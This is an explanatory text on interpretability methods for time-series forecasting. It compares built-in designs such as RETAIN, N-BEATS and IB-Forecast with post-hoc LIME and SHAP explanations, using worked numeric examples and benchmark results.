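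$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j, \qquad \text{score} = Wc + b$$

Only multiplication and addition lie between the record and the score, so the score splits into one contribution for each variable *k* at each visit *j*:

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\, x_{j,k}$$

Here *x<sub>j,k</sub>* is 1 if the visit's record includes item *k* and 0 otherwise, and *W<sub>emb</sub>*[:, *k*] is the column of the table for that item. Suppose a diagnosis has the column (1, 2), the visit has *β* = (0.8, −0.2) and *α* = 0.5, and *W* is (2, 1). Multiplying *β* and the column element by element gives (0.8, −0.4). Multiplying by *W* gives 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, and multiplying by *α* gives a contribution of +0.6. Unlike a variable selection weight, a contribution can be positive or negative, and all the contributions plus the constant add up to the score.

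The formula treats *α* and *β* as fixed, but the two recurrent networks calculate them from the whole record, so deleting an item with a contribution of +0.6 will not necessarily lower the score by 0.6. When Choi and colleagues added two heart medicines to one patient's record, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The medicines made negative contributions, but the contributions of the patient's valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank, because the weights on those diagnoses had changed.

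Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without, holding back 15% of them for the final test. They measured how often a model ranks a patient who developed heart failure above one who did not. RETAIN scored 0.871, the same as an ordinary recurrent network, while logistic regression on counts of the recorded items scored 0.790.

That success did not carry over to forecasting. Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, forecast the next value of three series, including the output of an Italian solar plant. RETAIN's root mean squared error on the plant's output was 250.7, worse than the 225.5 of ARIMAX, a classical statistical method. Their own model had an error of 156.3.

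IMV-LSTM is an LSTM in which each variable has its own part of the state. In the IMV-Tensor version, each part also has its own gates, so the network amounts to a separate LSTM for each variable, running in parallel. In the IMV-Full version, the network computes the gates from all the variables together. For example, temperature can then affect how much the network erases from the part of the state labelled "pressure", so that part no longer depends on pressure alone.

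Attention then summarises each variable's past, and each variable produces a forecast of its own. The final forecast is a weighted average of these:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_n \pi_n\, \mu_n$$

If the prediction is 120 units from past sales, 160 from the promotion and 100 from the weather, with weights *π* of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the forecast is 60 + 48 + 20 = 128 units. In IMV-Tensor, each of these predictions depends on only one variable, but the weights depend on all of them.

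Guo and colleagues found their own attention weights hard to interpret. On the solar data, the weights varied too much between training examples to rank the variables clearly. They therefore learn one importance score per variable while training the network. The score averages a weight that also reflects how well each variable's own forecast matched the outcome.

To check these scores, they retrained the model on only the top half of the variables. On hourly air pollution in Beijing, IMV-Tensor's error was 24.1 with half the variables and 24.3 with all of them. When they did the same with RETAIN, using its own contributions to choose the variables, its error rose from 31.1 to 49.3. The Palermo study's caveat about retraining applies here too.

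### Forecasts as sums of readable parts

The simplest design uses the same weights for every input. DLinear, from *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022), splits a series into a moving average and a remainder, multiplies each by learned weights and adds the results. A moving average is a weighted sum, so the model reduces to one fixed weight per past value for each forecast horizon.

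Suppose the forecast for next Saturday puts weights of 0.6 on last Saturday, 0.3 on the Saturday before it and 0.1 on today, and the shop sold 100, 80 and 50 units on those days. The forecast is 60 + 24 + 5 = 89. If the shop had sold 110 units last Saturday, the forecast would have been 6 units higher, whatever the sales on the other days. This does not always hold for RETAIN, because changing one input can change the weights on the others.

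Even an exact contribution depends on the reference point. Last Saturday's sales contribute 60 units to the forecast compared with selling nothing, but only 6 compared with a normal Saturday of 90 units. Both figures are correct, but a shop manager would probably want the second.

The fixed weights also limit the model. It cannot correct for a promotion that inflated last Saturday's sales unless the promotion is an input, and even then it can only subtract the same amount every time. On hourly traffic data, the latest hour in the window gets high weights in forecasts for the same time of day, and the highest in forecasts a whole number of weeks ahead. To draw a clear picture of the weights, the researchers started training from equal weights instead of random ones. This suggests that different sets of weights fit the data about equally well, and that the picture partly reflects the starting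 point.

*N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) builds the forecast from curves instead of weighted inputs. The network is a chain of blocks. Each block passes the window through four ordinary neural layers and produces a partial forecast and a reconstruction of the part of the window it can account for. The network subtracts the reconstruction from the window before the next block starts, and adds up all the partial forecasts to get the final forecast.

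In the interpretable version, the first three blocks can output only smooth polynomial curves, which serve as the trend. The next three can output only sums of waves, which serve as the season. For a horizon of four steps, time runs through 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the trend is 100 + 20*t* and the season is 8 cos(2π*t*), the forecast is as follows:

| Step | Trend | Season | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
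| 1 | 100 | +8 | 108 |
| 2 | 105 | 0 | 105 |
| 3 | 110 | −8 | 102 |
| 4 | 115 | 0 | 115 |

The sum is exact, but it explains only the shape of the forecast. The numbers 100, 20 and 8 come out of the four opaque layers, so the shop cannot tell which past Saturdays produced them. The split into trend and season is also not unique, because both sets of curves include a flat line. A trend starting at 90 with a season raised by 10 would give the same forecast.

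Oreshkin and colleagues report the accuracy of the median forecast of 180 networks, which need not equal the median trend plus the median season. If three networks have trends of 10, 12 and 8 and seasons of 1, 5 and 9, their forecasts are 11, 17 and 17. The median forecast is 17, but the median trend plus the median season is 15.

The readable version was nearly as accurate as an unconstrained one. On the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition, its average percentage error was 11.174, against 11.168 for the unconstrained version and 11.374 for the competition's winner. Its error was slightly lower than the unconstrained version's on M3, an older competition dataset (12.43 against 12.47), and slightly higher on tourism data (18.97 against 18.47).

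Neither design credits several variables in a way that adapts to the case. Generalized additive models credit variables by learning one curve for each and adding up their values, so that a promotion might add 14 units and a holiday subtract 4. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, extend them to sequences in a model named GATSM. They define an additive model for time series as

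$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{u=1}^{t} \sum_{m} f_{u,m}\big(x_{u,m},\, X_{:t}\big)$$

with one term for each variable *m* at each time step *u*. The second argument, *X<sub>:t</sub>*, is the entire history. The definition alone therefore guarantees nothing, since any model would satisfy it if one term contained the whole calculation and the others were zero. What limits GATSM is its architecture, in which the history can enter only through attention weights. Each variable has one curve for all time steps, which a reader can plot, and the model multiplies the curve's value by the weight of the time step. With a single set of attention weights, a promotion whose curve gives 28 contributes +14 on a day with a weight of 0.5. If something else in the history lowers that day's weight to 0.25, the same promotion contributes +7.

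*PatchDecomp*, by Tomioka and Yoshimura of Mitsubishi Electric, produces a forecast that is a sum of contributions from patches, which are whole stretches of data such as "yesterday's prices" or "tomorrow's expected demand". The network encodes each patch separately, so no patch's encoding contains data from another. A single attention step then combines the patches, and only linear steps follow, so the forecast splits into one curve per patch, which a user can stack on a chart. For one day in the Belgian electricity market, the largest contributions came from the most recent day's prices and the next day's expected demand and generation.

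The attention step makes these curves harder to read. If two patches have equal scores and values of 40 and 30, their weights are 0.5 each, so they contribute 20 and 15 to a total of 35. Replacing the first patch with one that has a value of 20 and a score one point lower changes the weights to 0.27 and 0.73, the contributions to 5.4 and 21.9, and the total to 27.3. The second patch's contribution rises by almost 7 although its data are the same.

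The network also subtracts each variable's average over the window at the start and adds the target series' average back at the end. Changing one patch shifts its variable's average, but the explanation does not attribute this shift to any patch. Static inputs have no curves, and Tomioka and Yoshimura list adding them as future work. However, the model emphasised about the same patches in each market over five training runs from different random starts, while the weights of a Temporal Fusion Transformer varied considerably in some markets.

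### A forecaster that must choose its evidence

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents IB-Forecast, a model that picks a small number of patches and computes the forecast from only those patches and some background information that it always keeps.

The first step is to normalise each series by subtracting its average over the window, *μ*, and dividing by its standard deviation, *σ*. The second is to subtract a learned seasonal profile *Q*, which records the typical value at each point of a cycle, such as each hour of the day. This leaves the deviation *D*. Suppose the shop's sales in the window average 100 units with a standard deviation of 20, and the profile for Saturdays is +1.0. Last Saturday's sales of 130 become 1.5 after normalising and 0.5 after subtracting the profile, which means they were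 half a standard deviation above those of a usual Saturday.

The model next cuts the deviations into patches of 12 time steps. A small Transformer, the gate network, takes the patches as input and assigns each one a probability. If the probability exceeds 0.5, the patch's gate opens and its deviations pass through unchanged. Otherwise the gate closes and the model replaces them with zeros. A zero deviation stands for the normal sales figure for that day, which for last Saturday is 100 + 20 × 1.0 = 120 units.

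In the last step, another network forecasts future deviations from what passed the gates, and the model restores the profile, the scale and the level:

$$\hat{Y} = \sigma\big(\hat{D} + Q\big) + \mu$$

If the forecast deviation for next Saturday is 0.2, the forecast is 100 + 20 × (0.2 + 1.0) = 124 units.

Training penalises forecast errors and any departure from the user's chosen share of open gates, such as 20%. It also penalises frequent switching between open and closed gates from one patch to the next. Because a gate that is either open or closed can't be adjusted gradually, training uses a smooth, noisy version of each gate to calculate the model's adjustments. In one window from a dataset with seven series, the model opened the gates for 16% of the patches, or about 9 out of 56.

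This guarantees that a closed patch cannot affect the forecast while the background and the open gates are held fixed. Zheng and colleagues state the condition about the background explicitly. It matters because the average and standard deviation come from the whole window, including closed patches. If last Saturday's sales had been 400 instead of 130 in a 90-day window, the average would rise by 3 units, and the forecast would change even with that patch closed. The seasonal profile also bypasses the gates.

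The gate network compares patches before selecting which to open, so a closed patch can also help determine which others open. A reader who sees only the open patches would miss that influence.

The explanation also lacks details a shop would want. An open gate doesn't show whether a patch raised or lowered the forecast, or by how much, and the same set of gates covers the whole horizon. The last network handles each series separately, so a promotion series could affect the sales forecast only by changing which sales patches have open gates, and could never be assigned a direct contribution of, say, +14 units.

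In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, opening only about 3% of the patches on one dataset raised the error by about 6% compared with using them all. On another, removing the seasonal profile raised the squared error by 10%. The forecast's accuracy evidently comes mostly from the background and a few patches, and the gates account for the rest.

### What transparency costs in accuracy

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she and her colleagues found that different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped far more, because it exposed errors in the data that they could then correct. She also argues on theoretical grounds that finite data usually allow many models of nearly equal accuracy,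 and that a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. She adds that finding it can take a lot of computation and expert effort.

She did not have raw sensor readings in mind, so forecasting needs its own evidence. Zheng and colleagues compared models on five standard datasets. Four record the oil temperature and load of electrical transformers in China, and the fifth has 21 weather measurements from Jena in Germany. Each model forecast from the previous 96 steps. The table gives mean squared errors on standardised data, averaged over horizons of 96 to 720 steps. Always forecasting the average would score roughly 1. TQNet is a black-box forecaster from 2025.

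| Dataset | IB-Forecast | PatchDecomp | DLinear | Temporal Fusion Transformer | TQNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (transformer, hourly) | 0.438 | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.581 | 0.441 |
| ETTh2 (transformer, hourly) | 0.381 | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.448 | 0.378 |
| ETTm1 (transformer, 15 minutes) | 0.383 | 0.384 | 0.403 | 0.487 | 0.377 |
| ETTm2 (transformer, 15 minutes) | 0.272 | 0.297 | 0.350 | 0.311 | 0.277 |
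| Weather | 0.244 | 0.253 | 0.265 | 0.275 | 0.242 |
| Overall | 0.344 | 0.358 | 0.407 | 0.420 | 0.343 |

IB-Forecast is about as accurate as TQNet here, so its restriction barely reduces accuracy. On a larger dataset of traffic readings from 862 sensors, its error was 9% higher than TQNet's, and making the gate network bigger did not close the gap.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer's last place is weak evidence about its design, because Zheng and colleagues ran it without the parts that handle static inputs and known future inputs. Their datasets have no static inputs, and they gave the models no known future inputs. Tomioka and Yoshimura tested it in conditions closer to its purpose, forecasting the next day's electricity prices in five markets with expected demand and generation among the known inputs. It had the lowest squared error in three markets, and PatchDecomp had the lowest in the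 other two.

DLinear's ranking also depends on the test. Tomioka and Yoshimura gave the models a look-back window of 512 steps. On ETTh2, DLinear almost tied with PatchDecomp, with errors of 0.318 and 0.343 at two horizons against 0.316 and 0.341. On ETTm1, DLinear was far ahead, with errors of 0.333 and 0.353 against 0.569 and 0.567. The two studies differ in other settings too, but a model with fixed weights plausibly needs a long window, because the window is its only way to adapt to each case.

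Such results have added to a long dispute over whether forecasting needs complex networks. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) describes FITS, a model that matches a leading Transformer on the standard benchmarks with only 10,000 to 50,000 parameters. It also reports practitioners' reply that Transformers have an advantage when outside variables and relations between series matter. If simple models do well on a benchmark, a transparent model can easily appear to lose no accuracy there.

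GATSM's results are consistent with this reply, although they come from single-output tasks, mostly classification. It had the best average rank of 16 models, including a Transformer, on eight datasets. On a small energy dataset, it explained 49% of the variance and the Transformer 26%, a gap Kim and colleagues attribute to overfitting by the larger Transformer. On air quality, GATSM explained 58% and the Transformer 71%. The researchers suggest that the black-box models do better there because the variables act in combination, as a promotion and a holiday in the same week might in the shop.

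## LIME and SHAP applied to a sequence

If a black box forecasts better than any transparent model, as the Transformer did on air quality, a shop may want to use it and still explain its forecasts. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the general case for using post-hoc methods to explain such models.

With these methods, developers can choose the most accurate model and explain it without retraining it. If a better model appears next year, staff can keep reading explanations in the same form. The shop can also adapt the explanation to the reader, giving a store manager the three largest scores and an analyst all of them.

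Post-hoc methods also put explanations of different models on a common scale. A variable selection weight from the Temporal Fusion Transformer and a trend curve from N-BEATS have no common unit, so a shop cannot use them to compare the two models. A post-hoc method would give both models scores in units sold. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) suggests using such comparisons as a check, by fitting several types of model and seeing whether their explanations agree.

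Ribeiro and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanation is the wrong choice when an exact explanation is legally required or a simple model is just as accurate. They also warn that explanations of single predictions can look inconsistent with one another, because a flexible model may use the same input differently from case to case.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from the same three researchers, who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It imitates the model only in the neighbourhood of one prediction, and it does so in four steps:

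1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of its values switched off, which for a forecast means replacing them with fill-in values such as averages.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the predictions.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a small linear formula to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the scores.

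In symbols, LIME looks for the formula *g* that solves

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

*f* is the model, *x* the original input, *z* an altered copy, and *z′* a list of ones and zeros that marks which values in the copy are kept from *x*. *G* is the set of allowed formulas. The loss *ℒ* sums the squared differences between the model's and the formula's outputs, each weighted by *π*, which shrinks as the distance *D* between *x* and *z* grows, at a rate set by the width *σ*. The penalty *Ω* keeps the formula short. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most *K* inputs, which they choose with a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero.

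Suppose the forecast for next Saturday depends on only two inputs, last Saturday's sales and next Saturday's promotion. Each input can be on or off, which gives four possible copies. In this invented example, a copy's weight halves for each input that is switched off.

| Last Saturday's sales | Next Saturday's promotion | Forecast | LIME's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 150 | 1 |
| on | off | 110 | 0.5 |
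| off | on | 120 | 0.5 |
| off | off | 100 | 0.25 |

The best linear formula starts at 91.1 units and adds 23.3 for last Saturday's sales and 33.3 for the promotion. The total is about 148, compared with the model's forecast of 150. The formula cannot match all four forecasts because the two inputs add 10 and 20 units separately but 50 together.

The scores also depend on the width *σ*. If each switched-off input cuts the weight to a tenth instead of a half, the scores rise to 28.2 and 38.2 for the same model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may fail where the model bends sharply, but LIME can measure and report how well the formula fits the altered copies.

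The best demonstration of LIME concerns text classification. A model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was 94% accurate on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them in the "Atheism" class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. A forecasting model could have a similar hidden fault, such as relying on a column that staff fill in only after the sales are known.

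### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's users choose the weights by rule of thumb. Their alternative, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the forecast and a base value, which is the average forecast when no input is known.

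A coalition is a subset *S* of the inputs that the method treats as known. If *F* is the set of all *M* inputs and *f*(*S*) is the forecast from coalition *S*, the score of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the forecast when input *i* is added to the coalition *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. A Shapley value is therefore an input's average effect on the forecast over all orders in which the inputs could be added.

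Two inputs can be added in two orders. If last Saturday's sales are added first, they raise the forecast from 100 to 110, and the promotion then raises it to 150. If the promotion is added first, it raises the forecast from 100 to 120, and the sales then raise it to 150. The sales raise the forecast by 10 in one order and 30 in the other, so their score is the average, +20. The promotion raises it by 40 and 20, so its score is +30.

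The usual justification for this formula is that no other rule satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the forecast minus the base value, here 20 + 30 = 150 − 100.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- **Dummy:** an input that never changes the forecast gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a forecast is the sum of two models' forecasts, each input's score is the sum of its scores for the two models.

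Lundberg and Lee prove a similar result from slightly different conditions. One condition, consistency, requires that an input's score not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every coalition. LIME's 148 breaks another, local accuracy, which requires the scores to add up to the forecast.

The axioms determine how to divide the credit once every *f*(*S*) is known, but not what the model should forecast when an input is absent. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP usually fills the gaps with values from other cases, as if the inputs were independent. This choice is central to the dispute over time order.

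For a linear model, an input's score is its coefficient times the difference between the input and its average. In the DLinear example, last Saturday's sales would score +6, which is their contribution compared with that of a normal Saturday.

### KernelSHAP

The formula needs the forecast for every coalition, and each additional input doubles their number. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the scores from a sample. It follows LIME's procedure but replaces the closeness weights with

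$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

in which the term in tall brackets is the number of coalitions of that size. With four inputs, coalitions of one or three inputs get a weight of 0.25 and coalitions of two get 0.125. LIME favours copies close to the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives nearly empty coalitions as much weight as nearly full ones. Nearly empty coalitions show what an input does on its own, and nearly full ones show what it adds to the rest.

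The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, which forces the linear formula to match both exactly. In the shop's example, it must give 100 for the empty coalition and 150 for the full one. The inputs add 10 and 20 on their own, which leaves 20 units of the increase unexplained, and the best fit splits these equally. The scores are +20 and +30, the same as from the two orderings.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes two equivalent ways to sample coalitions. A program can either draw them in proportion to their weights or draw them evenly and apply the weights in the regression. For each coalition, the program fills in the absent inputs from several background cases, runs the model on each filled-in version and averages the forecasts. Another approach samples random orderings of the inputs and averages each input's effect across them. In the experiments in *An unexpected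 unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), regression gave much more accurate estimates than sampled orderings for strongly non-linear models.

### One column per cell

LIME and SHAP take a row of separate inputs, but a look-back window is a table of variables by time steps. The standard solution is to flatten the window so that each cell becomes a column with a name such as "sales, 7 days ago". The method then scores the columns. The software package *shapr* (2025) treats a simple forecast this way, as a regression whose inputs are past values and whose outputs are the forecasts for each step of the horizon.

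Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, condensed four years of electricity readings from a French household into about 200 weekly totals. The nine input columns were the totals for the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and a count of holidays, which makes only 512 coalitions. They then applied SHAP and LIME to three models that forecast the next week's total: XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees), a random forest and a neural network.

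On the test weeks, XGBoost explained 69% of the variance and the neural network 21%. LIME and SHAP produced scores for both models despite this gap. A score of +0.23 for last week's consumption describes how a model used that value, and the model may be wrong about the household.

Larger windows need much more computation. A window of 168 hours with 4 variables has 672 cells, so an exact calculation needs 2⁶⁷² coalitions, a number with 203 digits. Sampling 2,000 coalitions and filling in each one from 100 background cases takes 200,000 model runs. *Chronos-2* reports that its model forecasts 100 series in under a second on a mid-range graphics processor, so one explanation could take up to 33 minutes. Each run returns the whole horizon, so explaining 24 hours takes no more runs than explaining one. But 2,000 coalitions is only about three per cell, so a second sample could give noticeably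 different scores.

Nixtla, which makes forecasting software, rates Shapley sampling "very slow" in its guide to explaining neural forecasters. Nixtla's default method is integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a blank input to the real one. In the guide's example, a forecast one month ahead comes with 85 scores, most of them for individual past months.

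Grouping cells reduces the number of coalitions to run. Treating each day of each variable as one input leaves 28 groups and about 268 million coalitions, which is still too many to run in full. Using seven groups leaves 128 coalitions, but the explanation can no longer show how much a particular hour contributed.

### Explaining a copy of the forecaster

Another way to save computation is to explain a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the forecaster. Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, did this for AutoGluon, an automated system that combines statistical methods, neural networks and pretrained forecasters. When they scored AutoGluon's inputs directly by shuffling them, the results were unstable.

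Zhao and Ma used daily Walmart sales in 70 series, each covering one department of one store. AutoGluon trained on 1,913 days and forecast the next 28. They then trained LightGBM, a tree model in the same family as XGBoost, to reproduce AutoGluon's forecasts, and applied a fast version of SHAP designed for trees.

Before training the copy, they rescaled each series by its own average and spread. SHAP scores add up to the difference between a forecast and a base value, and a common base value makes no sense for products with very different sales volumes. In their example, three products sell about 1,180, 117 and 12 units a week, an average of 436. Without rescaling, the scores for the lowest-selling product would have to add up to about −424, and most of that would be unrelated to its promotions or season.

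The scores explain LightGBM, the copy, rather than AutoGluon. LightGBM's inputs included calendar fields, rolling averages and a few past values that Zhao and Ma chose because people can interpret them. AutoGluon used a different set of inputs, so Rudin's objection to imitations applies in full.

The two models' forecasts agree well but unevenly. In Zhao and Ma's plots, the points lie close to the line of perfect agreement, but they give no overall figure. The copy matched AutoGluon less well on erratic series, such as one store's hobby department. This matters for a shop that wants to explain forecasts for single products, because by their measure only 496 of the 3,049 products were more predictable than noise, compared with 66 of the 70 department series.

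They also tested the explanations by adding an artificial price effect to the sales and retraining the copy. SHAP's scores for price had a correlation of 0.961 with the added effect. This shows that SHAP can recover a known effect from LightGBM, but not that AutoGluon used the price. A correlation also does not measure whether the scores are the right size.

When the copy and the original disagree, the scores add up to the wrong forecast. Zhao and Ma offer an optional correction that multiplies all scores by one factor, but admit it "lacks any theoretical support". If the base value is 100, the copy forecasts 110 and AutoGluon forecasts 130, the factor is 3, and a promotion score of +6 becomes +18. If AutoGluon forecasts 95 instead, the factor is −0.5 and every score changes sign.

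### Pretrained forecasters

Tools for explaining pretrained forecasters such as Chronos-2 or Google's TimesFM are recent. In *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (June 2026), Dai, Bader and Gysi listed seven open-source libraries that offered such models. Only two could explain the forecasts, and one of those was their own library, Darts, which estimates SHAP values by reordering the inputs.

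In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) avoided fill-in values by leaving out the inputs absent from each coalition. This is possible because pretrained forecasters accept windows of any length and any set of additional inputs. They forecast the next day's electricity load in the German state of Baden-Württemberg with Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, a forecaster built on a model for tables. The seven groups of inputs were four periods of past load, holidays, temperature and sunshine.

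The study removed the oldest load data by shortening the window. It removed more recent data by marking the values as missing for Chronos-2 and deleting the rows for TabPFN-TS. When no data remained, it used the average load as the forecast. Evaluating all 128 coalitions took about 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and 367 seconds for TabPFN-TS. The table shows each group's share of the total absolute scores over a year.

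| Input group | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the last day | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Load 2 to 7 days ago | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Load 2 to 4 weeks ago | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Earlier load | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Holiday | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Sunshine | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The common scale helps to compare the two models. TabPFN-TS used the holiday input, which also marks Sundays, to lower its Sunday forecasts, while Chronos-2 derived the weekly pattern mostly from past load. The scores can also help to diagnose an error. On 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas holidays, Chronos-2 underestimated the load. The holiday input correctly raised the forecast, but the low load of the day before pulled it down.

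The shares do not measure how much each group improves accuracy. The last three groups have only 11% of Chronos-2's total, yet without them its average error rose from 156 to 214 megawatts. Past load gets so much credit partly because the scores start from a flat average, which leaves past load to account for most of the daily curve. With all seven groups, Chronos-2's error was close to the 150 megawatts of a Transformer trained on almost nine years of local data. All these models were given the actual weather instead of a forecast, so their errors would be larger in practice.

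Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, extended the method to TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 and compared four models on nine hourly datasets. TimesFM-3 normally fills a gap with zeros or draws a line between the neighbouring values, and such a line reveals part of the data that the coalition is supposed to exclude. The researchers therefore passed the gaps to the model's internal mask.

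Calendar inputs accounted for 20–34% of the total attribution on holidays and at most 14% on other days. The scores also helped to explain why TiRex-2's forecast was too high for a holiday in Madrid's traffic data. The models received one input with the usual traffic for that weekday and hour, and another with the usual traffic on holidays. The holiday input lowered the forecast in three models, but in TiRex-2 the effects of the two inputs nearly cancelled out.

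Kreusel and colleagues computed these calendar inputs from past traffic and left them unchanged when a coalition withheld the past. The calendar's score therefore partly reflects past traffic. They did this on purpose to find out how much each model relied on the ready-made profile instead of the raw history.

When data is withheld, a score also depends on how the model handles gaps. Chronos-2 replaces a missing value with zero and adds a marker, so its forecast for a coalition reflects what it learned about gaps as well as what the missing data would have contributed.

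Simple experiments can indicate independently which inputs these models can use. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) gave pretrained models an observed input that led the target and so revealed its future values, but the models failed to use it. When Chronos-2 received the same information as a known future input, it forecast almost perfectly. A near-zero score for the shop's till transactions, also an observed input, could therefore describe the model correctly even if transactions help to predict sales.

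Other researchers look inside the models. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, studied an earlier Chronos model with 710 million parameters by training sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a long list. Switching off a single feature raised the forecast error in all 392 tests. Yet removing up to 64 features together from the last encoder layer lowered the error, which is hard to reconcile with each of them being useful. Mishra could label only 17% of the features, with labels such as "seasonality" or "level shift". These features describe patterns in the series and do not score individual inputs, such as the shop's sales last Saturday.

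## Do LIME and SHAP ignore the order of time?

LIME and SHAP treat the values in the look-back window as separate features. When Lim and colleagues introduced the Temporal Fusion Transformer, they wrote that such methods, "in their conventional form", do not consider the time order of the inputs. Their reasons were that LIME fits a separate linear formula for each prediction and SHAP considers neighbouring time steps independently. Since neighbouring steps usually depend on each other, they expected both methods to explain forecasts poorly, but they did not test either one.

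The phrase "in their conventional form" limits the criticism to the standard versions, so it does not cover adaptations for sequences such as TimeSHAP and FIT. The criticism combines five complaints, some stronger than others.

| Complaint | In full | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The scores do not show which time step mattered | No |
| Continuity | Successive forecasts get unconnected explanations | Yes, but most forecasters also compute each forecast separately |
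| Dependence | Fill-in values can be impossible next to their neighbours | Yes, with the usual settings |
| Direction | A later step can count as known before an earlier one | Yes, but this is a fault only for some questions |
| Arrangement | The methods never test whether the order of the values matters | Yes |

### Position and continuity

Each cell has its own column, so it gets its own score. Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, used flattened windows to forecast how many deals the consultancy Futurice would close each month. The inputs were measures of sales activity, such as hours spent in meetings, for the current month and the months before it. The most accurate model used three earlier months and had an average error of 9.29%. For December 2018, SHAP gave the highest score to November meetings about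 top clients. LIME's largest score was negative, for the hours sales staff spent in meetings in December.

Saluja and colleagues conclude that both methods captured the model's temporal dependencies, though their results support a narrower claim. Each score applies to a particular month, which answers the complaint about position, but no score describes how one month depends on another. The two methods also shared only three of their top five inputs.

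LIME and SHAP use dates only as labels. Their calculations don't treat 6 days ago as closer to 7 days ago than to 80 days ago. If someone shuffles the columns and adjusts the model to match, every coalition gives the same forecast as before, so every cell keeps its score.

Giving each lag its own column can also split a variable's effect into many small parts. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, point out that an economist usually wants the total contribution of interest rates and has little use for the share from the rate five months ago.

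They also warn that LIME's explanations may differ drastically from one time step to the next even when the model is stable. Suppose that on Monday, and again on Tuesday, the shop explains its forecast for next Saturday. LIME draws new altered copies and KernelSHAP draws new coalitions, so some scores change by chance. Each day's sales also move to a different column. Last Saturday's sales are under "2 days ago" on Monday and "3 days ago" on Tuesday. A chart of the scores by column then shows a jump where a chart by date might show none. The shop can reduce both effects by reusing the same random draws and lining up the scores by date.

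A forecaster with a fixed look-back window computes each forecast from scratch, so explaining each forecast separately matches how the model works. The Temporal Fusion Transformer also computes new weights for every forecast. If explanations must be continuous from one forecast to the next, built-in explanations do not meet that requirement either.

### Fill-in values that could never occur

*shapr* sets out the two main ways to fill in the inputs that a coalition leaves out:

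$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here *x<sub>S</sub>* holds the actual values of the known inputs, *X<sub>S̄</sub>* stands for the absent inputs, and 𝔼 is an average over their possible values. The marginal version draws the absent inputs from other cases, regardless of the known inputs. The conditional version draws only values that fit the known inputs. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula, but their estimation method computes the marginal one, as do almost all software packages since.

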